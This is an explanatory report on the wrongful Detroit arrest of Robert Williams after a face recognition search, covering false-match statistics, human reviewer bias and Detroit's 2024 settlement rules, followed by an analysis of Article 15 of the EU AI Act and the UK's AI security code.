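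Bussa's request for an arrest warrant said that face recognition "came back with a hit". According to the complaint, the request did not mention that the image was poor, that the photograph was expired or that the consultant had not seen the theft. A sergeant from the timekeeping office signed the request, and neither the prosecutor nor the magistrate received the video. Nobody checked where Williams had been that day. His lawyers say he was outside Detroit, driving home from work.

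Officers arrested him in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. When he held a picture of the thief beside his own face, the officers questioning him realised they had the wrong man. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

Good Morning America quotes the police department as saying that it "does not make arrests based solely on facial recognition" and that the investigator had also reviewed video, interviewed witnesses and held a line-up. According to the complaint, nobody took statements from witnesses in the shop. The video, the search and the line-up all depended on one blurred face, so they shared a flaw, as layered defences do when a single attack defeats them all.

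### How a search returns the wrong people

The software finds the face in an image and converts it into a set of numbers called a template. It then compares this template with the stored template of every photograph in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score. The score ranks the candidates, but it isn't the probability that two photographs show the same person.

An operator can have the system list only candidates who score above a threshold, or a fixed number of candidates however low they score. King concludes that Michigan used a fixed number, or a threshold low enough to have the same effect. Such a search returns candidates even if the culprit isn't in the gallery. All 486 results were wrong if the thief had no photograph in the gallery, and 484 were wrong if he had one and both algorithms found it.

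A threshold doesn't solve the problem in a large gallery. Take 10 million photographs of different people and a false match rate of one in a million, which means that one comparison in a million between two different people scores above the threshold:

Expected false matches = 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If the culprit is in the gallery and the software finds him, the list has about 11 names, each with a 9% chance of being right before anyone considers other evidence. If he isn't in the gallery, the list has about ten names, all of innocent people. With 49 million photographs, the same false match rate would produce about 49 false matches. A stricter threshold would remove many of them but miss more culprits, because a poor image lowers the right person's score towards those of strangers.

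These false matches also look like the culprit, because the software selected them for their resemblance. Identical twins are an extreme case, and they make up 0.7% of the US population, according to Grother, a co-author of NIST's face recognition reports.

### What the accuracy tests measure

The US standards institute NIST runs the best-known independent tests of face recognition. King cites accuracy of up to 99.99% for the best algorithms when searching 12 million mugshots under ideal conditions. The software is still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier, says that it came first in NIST's latest mugshot searches, including one of 12 million identities, and that it cut its errors on visa and border images by more than 40% compared with its 2025 entry. This is the company's own summary, and a police force can't tell from a first place how many errors to expect on its own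 images.

The accuracy of face recognition depends heavily on image quality. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes the low error rates it reports to mostly excellent mugshots, taken with the person's cooperation and an attendant present. Mugshots in another NIST test averaged 113 pixels between the eyes, about six times as many as in the Shinola frame. King knew of no large test on faces as small as the one in that frame.

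Accuracy also differs between demographic groups. In 2019 NIST found that false positive rates often varied by factors of 10 to more than 100, while the rate of missed matches usually varied by less than a factor of three. With good photographs, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China reversed this pattern, which suggests that the faces used in training affect error rates.

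NIST found more false positives for African American women in searches of 1.6 million mugshots, though not with every algorithm. The fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate, so a police force can reduce the difference by choosing its supplier carefully. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a table last updated in March 2025, tracks differences by age, sex and race for one-to-one comparisons.

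The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* objects that these ratios make small errors sound large. The trade group cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. The objection is fair for unlocking a phone, which involves one comparison. But in a search of a gallery of 10 million, a rate of 0.1% means 10,000 false matches and a rate of 0.01% means 1,000. A police system would need a much stricter threshold, but if the tenfold difference remained, one group would still face ten times as many false matches as the other.

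Nobody knows how much such differences contributed to Williams's arrest. King's research found that pairs of African American faces tend to get higher scores, even when the two faces belong to different people, which increases false positives at a fixed threshold. But Michigan's searches returned lists of a fixed length, which would have contained hundreds of wrong candidates whatever the thief's race. King counted five documented wrongful arrests by May 2023, all of Black men. That pattern is worrying, but five cases are too few to separate the effect of the software from the effects of whom police search for and whose photographs they hold.

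### Why test accuracy doesn't give the rate of wrongful arrests

The number of wrongful arrests depends on police work as well as software:

Wrongful arrests = searches × share that produce a wrong lead × share of wrong leads that end in arrest

If 10,000 searches produce wrong leads 20% of the time, police have 2,000 wrong leads. With the same software, they would make 20 wrongful arrests if 1% of those leads ended in arrest, and 200 if 10% did. NIST's tests can help estimate the rate of wrong leads only if the test images and gallery resemble those the police use. The tests don't measure how often wrong leads end in arrest.

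Known cases don't provide the rate either, because someone may never learn that a search led to their arrest. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* describes Williams as a rare complainant who was able to find out that one had. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if used alone. His figure was a rough impression of how often the technology misidentifies people, not how often it leads to wrongful arrests.

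### When a human reviewer helps

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that people's average error rate for matching unfamiliar faces is 10 to 30% in standard tests. Many modern algorithms are more than 99.9% accurate at comparing two photographs, so people will usually do better if they follow a good algorithm's advice. In the paper's 2024 experiment, people who trusted automation more gained more from the algorithm's help. The same researchers had earlier found that people working with an algorithm did worse than the algorithm alone, because they overturned its correct answers and missed its mistakes.

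Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, also found a benefit. In three experiments, participants in London judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with the actual output of a highly accurate algorithm as an aid. Only 10% of the pairs showed different people, and the algorithm helped participants with these. Overall accuracy was no different whether participants saw its similarity score or only its verdict, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. No participant did as well as the algorithm, which got every pair right.

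Automation bias becomes apparent when the software is wrong. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces labelled as the same person or different people. In all three experiments, people were less accurate when the label was wrong. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) describes an early experiment in which 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were unresolved. Participants followed the labels even when told to ignore them. The 2025 paper's own finding was that people rely more on the algorithm when hurried, which suggests that a quick approval is a weak check.

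The experiment closest to a police search is by Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. They showed 149 people recruited online a real surveillance image and three lookalikes whom the researchers presumed innocent. They randomly gave each lookalike a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84.

| Score shown | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
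|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The scores changed how similar the faces seemed, but not whom people identified. More worryingly, 110 of the 149 participants identified one of the three lookalikes as the criminal, although they could answer "none of them". In a second task, participants most often picked the man the researchers had randomly chosen to describe as having committed similar crimes. The participants were amateurs, and most did badly on an attention check, so the percentages may not apply to police analysts. But Stewart and Kukucka cite average error rates of around 30% for professional examiners in simulated searches.

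The length of the list makes the reviewer's job harder. If an examiner wrongly accepts any one lookalike only 5% of the time, and the judgements are independent, the chance of accepting at least one of ten is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A second reviewer helps less if they know what the first one decided. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites an experiment by Howard and colleagues in which made-up answers attributed to another person biased people's judgements of whether two faces matched. The supervisor who approved the match to Williams knew the analyst had already chosen him.

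Reviewers would be more useful if each examined a shuffled list of candidates, without scores or criminal records, and recorded an answer before learning anyone else's. Some fingerprint examiners have proposed removing scores and shuffling candidates for the same reason. Even then, reviewers can't recover details the camera didn't capture. They may help most by rejecting an image before the search, or by noticing evidence the software didn't use, such as a suspect's height.

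### Detroit's rules since 2024

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its procedures, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) includes the new rules, which address nearly every step that failed.

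| Failure in the Williams case | Rule since 2024 |
|---|---|
| Police searched for a shoplifter | Searches only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and first-degree home invasion |
| The analyst used a poor image | Examiners must reject unsuitable images and list any flaws in the image they use |
| Only the expired photograph matched | The report must give the dates of the matched photograph and of the person's other photographs in the database |
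| Detroit's staff forwarded the result unchecked | A second examiner and a supervisor must sign it |
| The consultant had not seen the thief and knew of the match | Only eyewitnesses may view a line-up, the officer running it must not know who the suspect is, and nobody may mention face recognition to the witness |
| The search led directly to a line-up | Police need independent, reliable evidence against the suspect first |
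| The search and line-up led to a warrant | Police need further independent evidence and written approval from two commanders |

The two rules on independent evidence matter most. Imagine that one lead in ten is right, that witnesses pick the culprit from a line-up 80% of the time, and that they pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time. After a witness picks the suspect, the chance that he is guilty is:

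(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 18%

Instead of a line-up, police might use phone records that place 95% of culprits near the scene but only 1% of innocent suspects. If the records place this suspect there, the chance that the suspect is the culprit rises to about 91%. Phone records are much stronger evidence here because an innocent person's resemblance to the culprit doesn't affect where their phone was.

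Some of the other rules are weaker. The rules set no minimum pixel count for a suitable image, although King recommends filtering images by objective measures. The second examiner confirms an existing lead, so the first examiner's choice can still influence them. Banning the photograph found by the search from line-ups would not by itself have protected Williams, because Bussa used a newer licence photograph of him.

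Detroit's history also gives reason to check compliance. In April 2019 its face recognition unit began requiring a second reviewer, but it did not apply the rule to existing leads, so the Williams lead stayed in use. That September the department restricted searches to violent crimes, yet more than three months later it arrested Williams over a theft. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) counts at least three publicly known wrongful arrests in Detroit. In one of them, in 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking while she was heavily pregnant, although the culprit had not been visibly pregnant. Because carjacking is a violent crime, the restriction on searches couldn't have protected her, but a rule requiring independent evidence might have.

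The 2024 agreement is easier to enforce than the earlier policies. The court can enforce it until June 2028, and the police can't propose weaker protections before then. Officers who break the face recognition rules risk dismissal. The department also had to audit arrests and warrants that followed searches from February 2017 to August 2023. It had to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence, but the audit clause doesn't require it to tell the people arrested. Weekly reports to the city's police oversight board must cover searches, leads and confirmed violations of the rules. They need not include how many leads proved wrong, the figure that would best show whether the checks work.

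### The case for the tool and the case for a ban

Supporters argue that a search can produce a lead when police have no name. King, despite his criticism of the Williams investigation, calls the technology a very powerful tool because it can search tens of millions of photographs in minutes, which no human could do. A ban would also leave police more dependent on witnesses and officers who try to recognise strangers unaided, and people often got this wrong in the matching experiments. With strict corroboration, an innocent person who is wrongly matched might face a few questions or a check of their phone records instead of a night in jail.

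Opponents reply that police have repeatedly ignored warnings and that innocent people suffer as a result. According to the ACLU's complaint, at least 20 US jurisdictions had banned police use of face recognition since 2019, including San Francisco, Boston and Minneapolis. The sponsor of Boston's ban objected to racial bias and to a chilling effect on civil liberties. Better software and stricter arrest rules could reduce the racial bias, but the chilling effect would remain even if every match were correct, because police could still identify people from photographs they had provided to get a driving licence.

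The evidence on errors supports a rule requiring corroboration more strongly than it supports relying on better software or extra reviewers. Whether a city should ban face recognition also depends on how many serious crimes police solve only because of it. Detroit's annual report must count the cases the technology helped with, but police might have solved some of those anyway. Local rules also have limited reach. Roughly 580 agencies and their subdivisions have access to Michigan's photograph database, according to the digital rights group EFF, but Detroit's agreement binds only its own police and agencies that ask them to run a search.

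## What European law requires under Article 15 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers the whole Union, whereas Detroit's rules came out of one lawsuit and bind one police force. The Act places most of its duties on organisations before they put a system into use, and the heaviest duties concern systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure, covering both accidental failures and attacks.

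The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses it. A city that builds and uses its own model, as Amsterdam did, is both a provider and a deployer.

### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. The first is if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second is if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including biometrics, essential services and law enforcement. The table applies the Act to systems like those in the earlier cases, as if organisations in the EU used them.

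| System | Status under the Act |
|---|---|
| Model that screens welfare applications | High-risk, because Annex III covers public authorities' assessments of who is eligible for benefits |
| Hospital sepsis alarm | Normally high-risk, as a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Police search for a suspect's face | High-risk, as remote biometric identification |
| Road sign recognition in a car | Article 15 does not apply directly, but vehicle law is due to adopt matching requirements |
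| Office assistant or general chatbot | Usually not high-risk, unless the provider intends it for a listed use |

Article 15 would therefore not normally cover Copilot, ChatGPT or Grok. The Act has separate duties for the general-purpose models behind them.

A provider can claim an exemption from high-risk status for an Annex III system that performs only a minor task, such as preparing files for a human decision. The provider makes this assessment itself and registers the system. Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines* notes that the exemption doesn't cover profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate people. A welfare risk score does this, so it can't qualify, even if a caseworker makes the final decision. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 state that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system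 is high-risk. The draft is not legally binding.

### Article 15, clause by clause

The first paragraph of Article 15, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which the system must maintain throughout its life. A hospital alarm that passed its tests at launch could therefore fall short later if the hospital's patients change. The second paragraph requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring performance, but doesn't set any.

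Article 15(3) requires the instructions to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Act doesn't specify which metrics to use, so a provider could declare high overall accuracy for a model even if most of the cases it flags are false alarms. Article 13 helps by requiring the instructions to describe the system's known limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

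The fourth paragraph requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those that arise when the systems interact with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans, such as returning to manual screening when a data feed breaks.

The same paragraph covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release, where biased outputs can shape the data the system learns from next. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible. Suppose a welfare office makes 60 checks on group A and 40 on group B, and 20% of the people in each group have made an error. It finds 12 errors in group A and 8 in group B. If the system divides the next 100 checks in proportion to the errors found, group A gets 60 again and the imbalance persists. If the system gives group A more than that proportional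 share, the gap widens. It is less clear whether the clause covers a model that stays fixed in use but whose provider retrains it once a year on the results of its own flags.

The fifth paragraph covers attacks by "unauthorised third parties". Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which tampers with ready-made components used in training
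- adversarial examples
- attacks on confidentiality, such as extracting personal details from a model
- flaws in the model itself

The defences against the first three have serious limits, as the experiments on planted text and altered signs showed. Prompt injection is not listed, but the general duty to resist attempts to alter a system's outputs is broad enough to cover it. An employee who bypasses review, as someone did at xAI, may not count as a third party. Article 17 partly fills that gap by requiring the provider to have a quality management system that includes procedures for managing changes.

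### The duties around it

Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify foreseeable harms and choose its metrics and thresholds before testing, which makes it harder to pick metrics afterwards that make the system look good. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and to reflect the place where people will use the system.

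Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias and override or stop it. Two competent people must separately confirm a face recognition match, though EU or national law can waive this for the police. Separate confirmation is important because the second review in the Williams case was not independent. Article 26 also bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on such a match.

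Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report once it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or a disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in ways that could hide the cause. Makers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, and report deaths and injuries under medical device law.

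### A benefits-screening model, step by step

Suppose a company sells a city a model that flags welfare applications for investigation. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, calls for documentation of accuracy, error rates and limits, and for reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. Some of its items are yes-or-no questions, so the company could answer yes even if its test results were poor. The table shows what a more useful file might contain, based on one reasonable reading of the duties rather than an official list.

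| Part of the file | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Harms such as a delayed payment or an unjustified home visit, and pass marks set before testing, such as a precision of at least 45% |
| Data | Where the past cases came from, how investigators labelled them, who was never investigated, and a check for bias |
| Accuracy | Precision, sensitivity and false positive rates on recent applications from a city that supplied no training data, overall and by group |
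| Robustness | Results with missing fields, duplicate records and a changed application form |
| Cybersecurity | Who can alter the training records, what happens when a tester plants false ones, and whether an outsider can extract applicants' data |
| Instructions | Declared accuracy, known limits, and how a caseworker can question or reject a flag |
| Monitoring | How the company will get investigation results from the city and compare them with its tests |

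To check for bias, the company may need sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, allows the company to use such data if no other data would work, under conditions that include deleting it afterwards. It gives deployers the same permission. The company then assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

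The city has its own duties. Before first using the model, it must assess the effect on fundamental rights, including who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the model and how people can complain. It can reuse parts of the impact assessment data protection law already requires. It must assign trained staff, follow the instructions, tell applicants it is using the model, keep the model's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it finds a serious risk. Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision based on the model's output can ask the city to explain the model's role in it. Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could have used such a right, although an explanation does not by itself overturn a decision.

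These duties would not have solved Amsterdam's main problems. The Act does not specify which of the conflicting fairness measures to use there. It also doesn't require a city to consult welfare recipients or follow their advice. Incident reporting would have been difficult too, because the provider would have had to judge from the pilot's uncertain results whether it had found a probable breach of equality law.

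### When the duties apply

The amendment moved the dates by 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The table lists the resulting dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including certain kinds of social scoring, and a duty concerning staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
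| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including telling people when they are talking to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as welfare and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

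The amendment did not postpone the chapter on monitoring and incident reports. But the chapter's duties concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027, so the duties probably have little practical effect before then. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. Data protection, equality and medical device law already apply. Data protection law, for example, restricts important decisions that a computer makes without human involvement.

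A welfare model that a city puts into service in November 2027 can run until August 2030 without meeting Article 15, unless its design changes significantly. An older system that is not intended for public authorities has no final deadline. The amendment does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change, and providers have a reason to argue that it doesn't.

### The missing standards

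Harmonised standards are meant to define "appropriate" in terms a provider can test. Following them is voluntary, but authorities presume that a system meeting a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal also meets the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. The others, including those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, were still in development.

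Under the amendment, a system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. It must still meet the article's requirements on accuracy and resilience to errors.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC responded to the delays by letting the AI standards skip a final round of voting. This saves time but gives outsiders one fewer chance to correct a draft. Critics object to the secrecy of the process as well as its speed. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are written.

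### The British alternative

The UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. That April, the European standards body ETSI used the code as the basis for a technical specification, TS 104 223, which divides the principles into 72 provisions.

| | Article 15 | UK code and ETSI TS 104 223 |
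|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, with fines | Voluntary |
| Systems covered | High-risk only | AI systems in general |
| Subject | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| Level of detail | Names kinds of attack and leaves the measures to the provider | Lists actions for developers and operators |

The British approach covers more of the attacks in the earlier cases because it applies to ordinary chatbots and office assistants. Developers who follow it secure their supply chain and document their data, models and prompts, which would have been relevant to LiteLLM and Grok. But companies don't have to follow it, and it would not help a patient whose sepsis was missed by an inaccurate alarm. ETSI has since turned the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223, but it is not a harmonised standard for the AI Act, so following it does not create a presumption that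 a system complies with the Act.

There is no good evidence yet that either approach works. The high-risk duties don't yet apply, so nobody can measure compliance with them. There also appear to be no published figures on how many organisations follow the UK code or the ETSI specification, or on whether those that do have fewer incidents.

### Objections and replies

Critics say providers cannot test their systems against words such as "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the gap between these legal terms and those that machine-learning researchers use. The legislators left the details to standards and benchmarks. A flexible law is reasonable, because one pass mark could hardly suit a sepsis alarm, a toy and a face recognition search. But until the standards arrive, the provider chooses both the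 measure and the pass mark, and an authority that disagrees has little to cite against that choice.

Providers of most Annex III systems also assess their own systems, and only the biometric ones among them can require an outside assessor. The Act relies on enforcement afterwards. Authorities can demand the provider's documents, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq. Epic's sepsis alarm did much worse in independent tests than in the company's own, which shows the risk of relying on a developer's results. Outside assessment has limits too, since an assessor may check the provider's file without testing the model on local patients. Still, the evidence from hospitals supports independent validation before a city uses a welfare model, which can cut off someone's income.

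Small firms have the same technical duties as large ones but fewer people to carry them out, so the European Parliament and Council have provided a simplified form for technical documentation and made quality management proportionate to a firm's size. They also extended a lower cap on fines to small mid-caps, firms that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can now be fined up to €3 million for most breaches, instead of €15 million. These changes reduce paperwork and financial risk, but not the cost of collecting good test data, which may be the larger expense.

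The legislators defend the delay by saying that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original dates would have raised costs without justification. The Commission also missed the 2 February 2026 deadline for its guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* dates the consultation on the draft to 19 May. A senior official had said in January that the Commission needed more time to provide legal certainty.

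That is a good reason to postpone the technical tests, since a provider could otherwise pay for them twice, but a weaker reason to postpone the other duties. A city can tell applicants that a model has screened them, train its caseworkers and assess who might be harmed without a robustness standard, yet the amendment delayed those duties by the same 16 months.
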